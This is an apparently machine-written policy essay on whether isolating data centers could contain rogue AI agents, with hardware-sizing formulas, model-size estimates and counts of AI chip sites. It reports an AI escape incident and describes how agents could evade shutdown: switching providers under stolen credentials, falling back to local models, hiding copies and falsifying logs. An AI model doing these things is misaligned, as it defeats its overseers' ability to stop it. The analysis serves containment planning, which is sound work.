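# Could Cutting Off Data Centers Contain Rogue AI Agents?

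## The containment argument and its four premises

A rogue agent is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and its operator, whatever the cause. One proposal for stopping such an agent is to isolate data centers, which means cutting their network links, their power or their customers' access. Capable AI systems run on specialised chips, most of those chips are in data centers, and every data center has network cables, a power supply and somebody who can switch both off. According to the containment argument, isolating a few thousand facilities would be enough. Critics answer that shrunken models can run on ordinary computers, which are too numerous and scattered to isolate.

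The dispute became practical in 2026, after agents at OpenAI escaped their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and American lawmakers proposed mandatory AI "kill switches". Companies can turn off individual servers, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) noted, but strong AI systems run across many of them, so no single switch can shut such a system down. Whether cutting off a few thousand data centers would be enough depends first on what a model needs to run.

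### What it takes to run a model

A large language model is a file of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers give a model's size in billions (B) or trillions (T) of parameters. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. Many developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the file, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

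Suitable hardware usually means accelerators, which are chips for the parallel arithmetic that AI requires, such as data-center GPUs. They need enough fast memory to hold the model's parameters, because the model uses them again for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. A mixture-of-experts model does less arithmetic by using only some of its parameters, called active parameters, for each token, but all the parameters normally still have to be in memory. An agent's compute footprint is the memory, processing speed, power and network capacity it needs to run.

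Training sets a model's parameters, and inference is running the finished model to produce output. Much thinking about controlling AI through its hardware concerns training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* observes that compute is easy to track as long as companies train in a few massive data centers, or in smaller but still large ones linked by dedicated fiber. But a rogue agent does not need to train anything. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, as *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out, so many more places could run a given model than could have trained it, and they tend to be smaller and harder to spot. Containment would therefore require a list of more than the world's training sites.

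Two techniques further reduce the memory a model needs. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so a 30B model that takes up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight takes up only 15 at 4 bits. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model is a different model, usually weaker, that has some of the larger model's abilities. A model that has been shrunk enough fits on commodity hardware, meaning the computers that consumers and ordinary businesses buy, including gaming PCs and workstations.

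### The argument at its strongest

An agent has to run somewhere, however well it deceives its overseers. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, points out that an agent can make its outputs and behaviour look normal but still consumes physical resources. The containment argument adds that a model capable of causing a catastrophe is so large that it needs many accelerators with very fast links between them. Such clusters are expensive and draw a lot of power, so companies and governments know where they are. Disconnecting them would stop the agent from running at a dangerous level, wherever its control programs and spare copies are.

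On this reading, defenders do not have to erase every copy of the agent, because weights on a disk do nothing until a machine runs them. The isolation has to last only until defenders have found the copies and fixed the security holes the agent used to move. If investigators can tell which facility hosts the agent, they need to isolate only that one.

The argument needs four premises, and it fails if any of them does:

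1. The hardware premise: a dangerous agent needs large accelerator clusters.
2. The location premise: these clusters stand in a few thousand known facilities.
3. The timing premise: people can cut the facilities off quickly enough, and in enough countries.
4. The remainder premise: whatever runs elsewhere is too weak to cause a catastrophe or to spread again.

The figure of a few thousand is an assumption of the argument until a count of the world's accelerators bears it out.

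The remainder premise is stronger than the hardware premise, though the two look like the same claim. If only clusters can run a dangerous agent, it seems to follow that nothing outside them is dangerous. But the remainder premise has to hold for all the leftover copies together, throughout the isolation and after it ends. A copy that can do little damage from a gaming PC might still be able to keep itself running, and then install itself in a data center once the links come back.

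The location and timing premises are demanding for a simpler reason. They require a large number of separate cuts to all succeed. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if there were 3,000 facilities and each attempt to disconnect one independently succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that all 3,000 attempts succeed would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. On average, three facilities would stay online. They would matter only if the agent had a copy in one of them or could reach one, but an agent that anticipates isolation has reason to place copies where a shutdown order is least likely to arrive.

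Published sources tend to support only part of the argument. For example, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (July 2025) describes a shutdown as relatively straightforward in technical terms, as long as the AI systems are in data centers. A forum commenter, spiritus dei, comes closer to the full position, claiming that superhuman systems "will not be running on laptops" and that emergency protocols for data centers would be faster than legislation. The comment gives no evidence for the claim about laptops.

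Bollinger and colleagues gathered better evidence by interviewing practitioners. A cybersecurity director told them that a frontier system, one near the best that exists, needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, and seventy-two or more in mixture-of-experts configurations. They infer that a small number of providers run frontier systems. A software engineer described the reasoning of models on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 as "extremely limited", and said that memory prices had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, which would push capable AI further toward the cloud. These are individual judgements from anonymous interviewees, and the study's infrastructure chapter drew on only four interviews.

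They also support the hardware premise much better than the location premise. Eight GPUs fit in one server and seventy-two in one rack, and a company or university can keep a rack in a basement. If a dangerous agent needs no more than that, "large cluster" is misleading, and the places to isolate include many that would not be on any list of major data centers.

### Three cases

How isolation works depends on where the agent's model runs.

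A hosted-model agent runs a control program on any computer and sends every query to a model in a provider's data center. Some ordinary coding assistants already work this way. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, handles files on the user's machine while a model behind Anthropic's servers does the reasoning. The provider can stop such an agent without finding the user's machine, by closing the account or no longer serving the model, so that the next query goes unanswered. But an agent may hold accounts with several providers, under false names or with stolen credentials. The expense is unlikely to be much of an obstacle, since Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent produces upwards of 5 million tokens a day, for around $75. Isolating the providers' data centers would cut off all those accounts at once, along with every legitimate customer's. Nicolas Papernot,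 a computer-security researcher at the University of Toronto, calls the costs of using compute as a kill switch "enormous" in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*.

The containment argument fits best where an agent runs its own copy of a frontier model's weights on accelerators that it has rented, stolen or been given by its operator. Closing an account with the developer doesn't stop such an agent. Someone has to find the cluster and either cut its network links, which isolates the model but leaves it running, or cut its power, which stops it. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical firm that licenses the weights of a closed model, adapts them for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a shared data center, under terms that give the developer no operational control. They conclude that authorities would most want a power shutdown for a moderately dangerous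 system on identifiable hardware. Identifying the hardware may be hard, however, because in their scenario the agent feeds the firm falsified logs.

A self-hosted small model runs on commodity hardware, possibly on many machines at once. It doesn't depend on a provider, an account or rented hardware, so isolating data centers does not affect it. According to Bollinger and colleagues, a fully local agent leaves almost no external traces. Papernot, discussing AI that spreads as a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), told AFP that defenders would have to interrupt all the copies simultaneously, "device by device by device". *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* finds it unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that has spread widely across personal computers. For a self-hosted small model, the containment argument therefore depends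 entirely on the remainder premise.

Agents can also combine these arrangements. A small model on a home computer could serve as the control program for a stronger hosted model and keep running on its own when the connection drops. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a similar setup in experiments that Anthropic published in October 2026. A very large model on a separate server directed the installation of small models on other machines. Cutting off that server would presumably have stopped the spread but left the small models in place.

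### The counterargument and what it attacks

The reply about compressed and distilled models usually targets the hardware premise. *Small models, big threats* (2026) supports this reply by noting that high-performing models are becoming smaller while consumer chips grow more powerful, so widely available MacBooks can run many advanced models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) suggests that a capable rogue system could also reduce its own hardware needs by using distillation, switching to a different model or adopting more efficient inference software, though it grants that the most capable models may still need specialised infrastructure.

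The reply must also defeat the remainder premise by showing that a model that runs on a laptop is dangerous, or at least able to spread. In Anthropic's October experiments, models under 30B parameters could complete many of the steps for copying themselves to other devices but struggled with the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, and Anthropic warned that replicating models would have no central switch-off point. Tom's Hardware points out that the models that could copy themselves reliably were too large for cheap devices. Anthropic stressed that it had not demonstrated a fully autonomous rogue system spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

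So the reply currently combines facts about two different models, one small enough and the other capable enough. That may change, since Anthropic estimated that small models would replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Even then, spreading is far from causing a catastrophe, and that gap matters for any scenario like the "rogue replication" that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, analysed in 2024.

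A separate objection is to the location premise, not the hardware premise. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on a cluster nobody monitors. Preventing people from running the model could become effectively impossible if the weights are public, though authorities might still stop the spread if only a limited group has them. The location objection looks stronger for now because it doesn't require the model to be compressed or to lose any ability. A mid-sized company could obtain the eight to seventy-two GPUs mentioned in the interviews.

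The timing premise can also fail. Colgan and colleagues concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other hardware faster than people can detect it and order the shutdown. Small models increase this risk because a smaller file takes less time to copy and more machines can receive it.

Some versions of the reply overstate what responders would have to find. They need to find the machines that run the rogue agent's copies and those it could move to next, which may be a very large number but is not every device with AI on it. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point, in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, says that AI is on phones and laptops as well as in data centers, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down, but most of those devices run software that has nothing to do with the rogue agent.

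### The comparison with quarantine

Quarantine works in an epidemic when the hosts are few, known and reachable. Health authorities ended the 2003 SARS outbreak largely by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, which worked because people mostly infected others after falling visibly ill. Influenza is much harder to stop this way because people can pass it on before they feel sick. By this analogy, a frontier model in a known data center should be easier to contain than a small model running on home computers around the world.

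The comparison with disease is less accurate about how isolation ends. An infected person usually recovers or dies, but weights stored on a disk can last for years. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats containing a rogue agent as enough to begin recovery, though recovery is much easier once the agent is completely neutralized. It also warns that a contained agent would probably not reveal itself, which would tempt people to restore the infrastructure they had disabled. Weeks without a new case are decent evidence that an epidemic is over, but weeks of silence from a disconnected agent are weak evidence that it is gone, because a dormant copy would also be silent.

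## How much hardware a running agent needs

A machine needs enough fast memory to hold the model and enough memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip reads that memory) to produce tokens at a useful speed. Two short formulas give these requirements, and for most models they point to much less hardware than the phrase "large accelerator clusters" suggests.

### Memory

The weights need this much memory:

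memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A 27B model needs 54 GB of memory for its weights at 16 bits per parameter, a common format for finished models. At 4 bits, the weights take up 13.5 GB, so they fit on a 16 GB gaming graphics card with little memory left over.

Real 4-bit files are larger than the formula predicts, because engineers keep the most sensitive layers at 8 or 16 bits and each small block of 4-bit numbers needs a scaling factor. The formula gives 275 GB for the 550B model Nemotron 3 Ultra, but NVIDIA's file is 352.3 GB. The download page for *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B NVFP4* lists about 80 GB, while the formula gives 64 GB. Both files are roughly a quarter larger than predicted, so it is reasonable to add that much when estimating what an agent needs.

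A running model also keeps a cache. For every token in its context (the instructions, files and record of earlier steps it is working from), it stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In the standard design, the cache for one session takes up:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens in the context

The factor of 2 is there because the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token in each head. For example, a hypothetical 27B model with ordinary dimensions might have 64 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, stored at 2 bytes per number. Each token then adds about 0.26 MB to the cache, so 100,000 tokens add 26 GB, almost twice the size of the 4-bit weights. Four such sessions at once would need 105 GB of cache, though they would share one copy of the weights.

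This matters especially for agents, because they build up long records of what they have done. NVIDIA halves the memory Nemotron's cache needs by storing it at 8 bits, and some of the model's layers are Mamba layers, whose memory doesn't grow with the context. vLLM's setup guide *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* suggests lowering the maximum context from its default of 262,144 tokens to save memory. An agent could also summarise its history and discard the original, at the risk of losing details it later needs.

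### Speed

A model normally writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every active parameter from memory. For a single session, this sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Generating each token requires reading roughly (active parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) bytes, plus the session's cache. An H100, a data-center accelerator with 80 GB of memory, reads about 3,350 GB per second, so it can run a 27B model at 4 bits at no more than about 250 tokens per second. A gaming card that reads 1,000 GB per second could reach at most about 74 tokens per second, faster than a person can read.

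A model's total parameters determine how much memory it needs, while its active parameters determine how fast it runs. Two models from the French company Mistral show the difference. Mistral Medium 3.5 is a dense 128B model, so it uses all its parameters for every token. Mistral Small 4 is a mixture-of-experts model with 119B parameters, of which about 6.5B are active. A user's guide, *Running Mistral Small 4 (119B MoE) on DGX Spark with SGLang*, describes fitting Small 4's 66 GB file into a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. That desktop reads about 273 GB per second from memory, so the formula gives a ceiling of roughly 84 tokens per second for Small 4 and only about 4 for Medium 3.5, though the two models need similar amounts of memory.

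Measured speeds for the dense model are low. In a *Performance report* on NVIDIA's forum, another user got about 2 tokens per second from Medium 3.5 on a simple setup, and between 7 and 9 with speculative decoding. In this technique, a small helper model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so one pass through the large model's weights can yield more than one token.

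The same user's machine read new text at about 190 tokens per second. Reading speed is limited mainly by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth, since the chip can process many input tokens in one pass. At that rate, an agent would need almost nine minutes to read 100,000 tokens of code or documents before it wrote anything. Slow reading could handicap an agent on weak hardware as much as slow writing.

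### Three model sizes

The table shows the formulas' results for a small model, a large open-weight model and a hypothetical 10T model about ten times the size of the large one. The 10T model is assumed to have 5 percent of its parameters active, the same share as Mistral Large 4.

| Model | Active parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | 80 GB accelerators to hold the 4-bit weights |
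|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, dense | 27B | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| Mistral Large 4, 1.05T | 52B | 2.1 TB | 525 GB | 7 |
| Hypothetical 10T | 500B | 20 TB | 5 TB | 63 |

A single 80 GB accelerator is enough to run a working agent. In the hacking experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a 27B model ran on one, which has room for the model's weights even at 16 bits, and a 122B model ran on two. The larger model's weights would need 244 GB at 16 bits, so they must have been stored at lower precision to fit into 160 GB.

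Mistral Large 4 is a better test of the hardware premise, and it needs one server, with either four or eight accelerators. Mistral (2026) lists it at 1.05T parameters with 52B active, and anyone has been able to download the weights since the end of October 2026. The 4-bit file is about 610 GB, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), compared with the 525 GB implied by the parameter count. On a server with eight 80 GB accelerators, which has 640 GB, that would leave only 30 GB for the cache, or one long session of the kind illustrated above. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, reports that Mistral asks for four B200 or B300 accelerators, which are newer and have more than twice as much memory each. The 8-bit version is over 1 TB. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that all the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight GPUs.

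Large 4 can even run without a server. Spider's Web says that engineers at Hugging Face ran it on a single Apple desktop with 512 GB of memory, at about 15 tokens per second. The 4-bit file doesn't fit into 512 GB, so they must have used a smaller version, averaging less than 4 bits per parameter. Apple's chip reads 819 GB per second from memory and would need to read roughly 25 GB per token, so the ceiling would be about 32 tokens per second, roughly twice the reported speed. If the model were dense, the chip would have to read every parameter for each token, and the ceiling would be below 2 tokens per second. Compressing a model this far can reduce its ability, but Lautier points out that nobody had published a measurement of the loss for Large 4.

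Large 4 is behind the frontier. Lautier ranks it fifth among open-weight models on a general intelligence index. In blind comparisons published by Mistral, graders preferred the coding work of Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, 78 percent of the time. But Mistral also reports that Large 4 scored 51 percent on an index of finding, reproducing and patching software vulnerabilities, close to the best open-weight models. Those skills are useful to an agent trying to break into other machines. If a model of this kind is dangerous enough to worry about, then so is a single server running it.

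Adding a quarter to the 10T model's 5 TB gives 6.25 TB, which requires 79 accelerators with 80 GB each, or ten servers of eight. With newer equipment, the model would fit in one rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 accelerators, which has about 13 TB of fast memory. The rack is expensive and needs industrial cooling, but a single building might hold hundreds of racks.

The ten older servers wouldn't need very fast links between them either. An operator can split a model by layers, so that each server runs its own layers and passes a short list of numbers to the next. If the list has 16,384 numbers of 2 bytes each, that is about 33 kB per token, and a 1 GB per second link could carry 30,000 tokens per second. A single session would have to go through the servers in turn, but a server with eight H100s can read the 250 GB of active weights about 107 times per second, which would allow up to about 107 tokens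 per second. Real speeds would be lower, and the accelerators inside each server would still need fast links to each other. Even so, the claim that a dangerous model needs a specially networked cluster looks weak for inference, even at 10 trillion parameters.

### How large the closed frontier models are

The leading closed developers don't publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders have to infer them. The older method infers size from a model's price and speed, using assumptions about the provider's hardware. Epoch AI used it to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o has about 200B parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400B, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. The original GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8T. These models are now old, but the estimates suggest that frontier models don't always grow with each generation.

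A newer method estimates a model's size from how much it knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. A model can't work out the founding year of a minor museum, so it has to have stored it, and storage takes parameters. Li fitted the relationship between accuracy and parameter count on 93 open-weight models of known size, then applied it to closed models. The estimates were about 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 90 percent prediction interval is roughly a factor of three in either direction, so GPT-5.5 could have from about 3 trillion to 29 trillion parameters.

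The uncertainty may be even wider, because the largest model in Li's calibration set has 1.6T parameters and both estimates extrapolate well beyond that. Li also warns that models trained to refuse many questions look smaller than they are. On the other hand, the method mostly measures total parameters rather than active ones, and total parameters determine how much memory a model needs.

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, sets a lower bound on a model's size by testing how well it predicts the next word of famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. The bounds held for all 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models in the validation. Results for 21 closed models suggest that some developers have made their models much larger from one generation to the next, while others have kept theirs below a certain size. The method assumes that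 all developers trained on the famous texts to about the same extent, which is plausible but hard to check for a closed model.

The wide range doesn't matter much for containment. At 4 bits, and with a quarter added, a 9.7T model needs about 6.1 TB of memory, or ten servers with eight 80 GB accelerators each, or about half of one GB200 rack. A 29T model needs about 18 TB, or two such racks. A developer that prefers 8 bits for accuracy would need up to twice as much memory. These hardware estimates are roughly in line with the 72 or more GPUs that Bollinger and colleagues' interviewee gave for mixture-of-experts models.

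The estimates also cover only existing models, and a dangerous model could be smaller. Li argues that reasoning skills compress into fewer parameters over time while stored facts do not. An agent that can look facts up may therefore need fewer parameters than a frontier model has.

### One server can run many agents

The speed formula is for a single session, and it makes large models look wasteful because the chip reads gigabytes of weights to produce one word. Providers avoid this waste by batching, in which the server handles many sessions together and reads each weight once for all the sessions that need it. With a mixture-of-experts model, the benefit grows more slowly as sessions are added. Large 4 has 128 experts and picks four of them for each token, along with one that it always uses, so a handful of sessions will mostly use different experts. With hundreds of sessions, the server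 reads nearly all the experts, and the sessions share those reads.

NVIDIA claimed in December 2025 that its GB200 systems could run Mistral Large 3, a 675B model with 41B active parameters, at over 5 million tokens per second per megawatt, while giving each user 40 tokens per second. That works out to 125,000 simultaneous sessions per megawatt, or 8 watts per session. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so it would support 15,000 sessions.

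This is a vendor's figure and probably assumes short contexts. Agents with long contexts would fill the rack's memory before they reached that throughput. If every session needed the 26 GB of cache in the earlier illustration, the rack would have room for only about 500 sessions rather than 15,000. Cache designs that use less memory would let it hold considerably more, but a headline throughput figure is still a poor guide to how many agents a rack can run.

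Still, a population of agents needs much less hardware than one agent's footprint multiplied by the number of agents. The highly active agent that Bollinger and colleagues described averages 5 million tokens a day, or 58 per second. At NVIDIA's rate, a server drawing 10 kilowatts would produce 50,000 tokens per second, enough for about 860 such agents. If the true rate for long-running agents were a tenth of that, the server would still support 86. The Apple desktop, at 15 tokens per second, would produce about a quarter of what one such agent needs.

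The power draw wouldn't reveal a small group. VRLA Tech's *Mistral Medium 3.5 Released* says that a system with four H100 or H200 accelerators can draw over 2,500 watts under sustained load, about as much as an electric kettle. At the same rate, eighty accelerators would draw 50 kilowatts, which would stand out in an apartment building but not in a factory or a small commercial data center.

Batching also determines what an agent pays. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, so a busy agent's 5 million output tokens a day would cost $10.50. Input costs extra, which can add up when an agent rereads a long context at every step, although Mistral charges a tenth of the input price for text it has already cached. If an accelerator rented for $4 an hour, a made-up round figure, the four that Large 4 needs would cost $384 a day, as much as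 the output of about 37 busy agents through Mistral. A single agent that pays for its own computing would therefore save money by using a provider. It would rent accelerators mainly to escape the provider's control or to run a sizeable group of agents.

The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to how many machines responders have to find. Shutting down one rack could stop thousands of agents, but a single overlooked server could keep dozens running on the same model as before.

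### Training needs the cluster

Running a copy of a frontier model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the belief that frontier AI needs enormous facilities comes mostly from training. According to Lautier, Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips, and the 4-bit version runs on four accelerators. That is a ratio of roughly a thousand to one, though the two counts are not of identical chips. For the older Large 3, Mistral reports training on 3,000 H200 accelerators, and the vLLM guide describes running the finished model at 8 bits on eight H200s, a ratio of 375 to one.

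Training needs much more hardware than running a model because it has to process trillions of tokens within a few months, and because the machines constantly exchange updates to a shared set of weights. Running the finished model requires neither. Many copies can work independently, and if one server fails, the others keep running.

AI companies also have so much hardware because they serve a huge number of customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference together. A rogue agent with one copy of the weights has no customers, so it would not need the share of hardware used to serve them.

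So the hardware premise is false as literally stated. A trillion-parameter agent needs a server, and the largest models that outsiders think exist would probably need between a few servers and three racks. A weaker premise holds, which is that a frontier model needs data-center accelerators, or at least unusually well-equipped machines, to run at a useful speed. This still helps defenders, because most laptops and gaming PCs fall far short of that requirement. But defenders would also have to isolate any hospital, trading firm or university department with the right server.

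Defenders could also argue that an agent would have to do a lot of work to cause a catastrophe, and that keeping one copy running wouldn't be enough. Bollinger and colleagues note that AI capability is coming to depend less on training compute and more on inference, meaning that models do better when they spend more tokens on a problem. An agent on one server would have the same weights as it had in a large cluster but much less thinking time. Cutting it off from large clusters would set it back a great deal if it needed millions of attempts to break into a well-defended system, or wanted to do research at the pace of an AI company.

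This seems like the best remaining case for the hardware premise, though it supports a claim about speed and scale more than one about safety. A server that can run dozens of busy agents can do a lot in a month. Some harmful tasks, such as copying weights to another machine, take few tokens. How much the limit matters depends on how long the isolation lasts and what the agent is trying to do.

### Agents that use someone else's hardware

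An agent that uses a hosted model needs hardly any hardware of its own. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* lists the hardware used to run each model, but leaves the entries for Claude and GPT blank because they ran on their providers' machines. At 58 tokens per second, a model outputs a few hundred bytes of text per second. An old laptop on a home connection could receive that and also send the model its context.

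An agent that uses a hosted model still needs computing hardware, but that hardware is in the provider's data center and under the provider's control. Bollinger and colleagues therefore regard traffic to the providers as the most reliable place to detect a rogue agent. They say every reasoning step of a frontier-capable agent has to pass through a small number of cloud companies, and that outsiders can see less and less as an agent moves from cloud hosting to a fully local setup.

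When the provider cuts the agent off, the control program keeps its files, passwords and notes but has no model to interpret them. It could continue if it had another model to call. Switching providers is technically easy because many services accept requests in nearly the same format. A programmer, or the agent itself before the cutoff, could write a control program that tries the next service on a list whenever one stops responding.

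It is less clear whether the agent would still be the same agent after switching models. If its goal came from its original model's training, a different model reading the same notes might not share that goal. The new model might also refuse to help. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests on average, though an agent's notes may describe its next step in terms that don't look malicious.

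Open-weight models remove this difficulty because several companies can host the same weights. An agent running on Large 4 could lose its account with Mistral and continue with the identical model elsewhere. Lautier names Microsoft as the first cloud company to serve Large 4. Mistral requires hosts to obtain a commercial licence, but that requirement doesn't stop someone with four suitable accelerators from running a private copy. To stop such an agent, responders would have to reach every host willing or careless enough to serve it.

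The last fallback is a small local model. An agent could store a 27B model, a 13.5 GB file, on a gaming PC and switch to it if all the hosted services stopped working. The agent would then be slower and less capable, but it would keep running.

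## Where the world's AI chips are

A few thousand facilities probably hold most of the world's AI computing power. Many more places that data center counts don't include could have a server able to run a large model. Whether the location premise holds therefore depends on how small a cluster defenders have to worry about.

### Data centers of every kind

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers with a power capacity of at least 0.1 megawatts (MW). It estimated that 335 to 1,325 of these had more than 10 MW, enough to host a large supercomputer, and that about 140 had more than 100 MW. Both ranges are given with 70 percent confidence, which leaves a 30 percent chance for each that the true number lies outside it.

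The ranges are wide because companies that own their data centers rarely report them. Shared facilities, where companies rent space, are better documented, but counts of those vary too. In March 2023, one directory listed about 2,200 shared facilities and another more than 8,500. If shared facilities make up 40 percent of the total, as Pilz and Heim assume, the lower figure implies 5,500 data centers worldwide and the higher one 21,250. A newer commercial list, DC Hub's *Data Center Facilities Directory*, had 18,121 entries in August 2026. It includes Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, which had no AI computing capacity yet, according to Epoch AI.

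These totals overstate how many data centers matter for containment, since most run websites, banking systems, video streaming and the like. Pilz and Heim say that only a small fraction of the large ones host considerable AI clusters. But their count also misses some sites that do matter, because it leaves out anything below 0.1 MW. An NVIDIA server with eight H100 accelerators has a power capacity of 10.2 kilowatts, so a room with ten of them, enough for a 10-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, would need about 0.1 MW before cooling and would barely qualify. A single server would fall far below the cutoff.

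### Sites built for AI

Epoch AI's database, which covers only sites that run specialised AI hardware, listed 99 sites at the end of November 2026. Their combined capacity was 15.7 gigawatts (GW) for computing equipment, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overhead. For comparison, Pilz and Heim estimated that the entire data center industry used about 45 GW in 2023.

Epoch finds the sites through news reports, company announcements, building permits and satellite images. In the images, large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Epoch uses the number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers use, and from that how many chips there are. This works for a building that uses as much power as a town, but not for a server rack in an office basement, which has none of these features.

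Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the listed sites are in the United States and opened in 2024 or later. Epoch warns that the database may miss many sites under 100 MW that together have significant capacity. Epoch can also have trouble analysing large buildings, such as Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

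The missing 54 percent is the problem for the location premise. If power use is proportional to computing capacity, the unlisted sites need about 18 GW for their computers. There would be about 370 of these sites if they averaged 50 MW, 1,800 at 10 MW, and 18,000 at 1 MW. These averages are illustrative, but the listed sites average 159 MW, and Pilz and Heim put a typical new data center at about 20 MW, so an average between 10 and 50 MW seems more plausible than 1 MW. Including the 99 listed sites, most of the world's AI computing capacity would then be in roughly 500 to 2,000 places.

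The containment argument's figure of a few thousand data centers is, if anything, too high for the bulk of the capacity. Governments could make a better list than Epoch, which relies mostly on public information. Electricity companies know who their large customers are, and a 10 MW building is hard to connect to the grid without anyone noticing.

One entry on such a list can cover several buildings, though. Epoch counts buildings as a single site if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 km, whether or not a network links them. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it estimates 147 MW of total power per building, and the computing equipment across the site can use 824 MW. Responders might have to isolate several buildings with separate power and network connections.

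### Who owns the chips, and in which countries

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. According to Epoch, sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. The rest were presumably in transit, in storage or waiting for a building to be finished.

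Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about 25 percent, equivalent to around 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies had just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips.

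Companies often use AI chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns those chips to the cloud companies that provide them. The data doesn't give the chips' locations, and American companies often build data centers abroad. It also includes a significant "Other" group of customers that are neither Chinese nor among the largest cloud companies and AI developers. Responders would find these owners the hardest to contact.

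Customs records are a better guide to location. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China. That leaves roughly 18 percent for all other countries, which would be 3.6 million H100-equivalents of the stock at the end of 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of large systems, with 75 percent of the computing performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Pilz and Heim put only about a third of all data centers in the United States, so AI hardware is much more concentrated there than data centers in general.

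The world's five largest AI data centers together hold perhaps 13 percent of its AI computing capacity. The largest at the end of November was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 MW of computing equipment and the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. That is about 8 percent of the power capacity of Epoch's 99 sites, and so perhaps 4 percent of the world's AI computing. Disconnecting all five sites would be a drastic step, and it would still leave almost nine-tenths of the world's capacity running.

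Colossus 2 also shows how quickly a list becomes outdated. Epoch AI put the site at about 946 MW in September 2026 and still gave that figure on November 27. Three days later, it had raised the figure by 300 MW and its estimate of the site's computing capacity by 363,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI can't have installed that much hardware in three days, so the earlier entry was presumably out of date. If so, the most closely watched AI site in the world had more unlisted hardware than most other large sites have in total.

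### The threshold decides the number of targets

In June 2026, 25 sites in Epoch's database had at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch expected about nine more to pass that level by the end of the year. Fewer would have 100,000 physical chips, because many newer chips count as more than one H100. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* says the listed sites held 5.2 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March. The other 15 million could fill at most 150 more sites of this size, and probably fill far fewer.

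Lower thresholds are much harder to apply. A thousand H100s need only about 1.3 MW, well below the 10 MW at which Pilz and Heim call a data center large. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page mentions a separate database of over 500 known GPU clusters and supercomputers of various sizes, but the database doesn't estimate how many exist. There isn't even a partial list of sites with at least eight accelerators.

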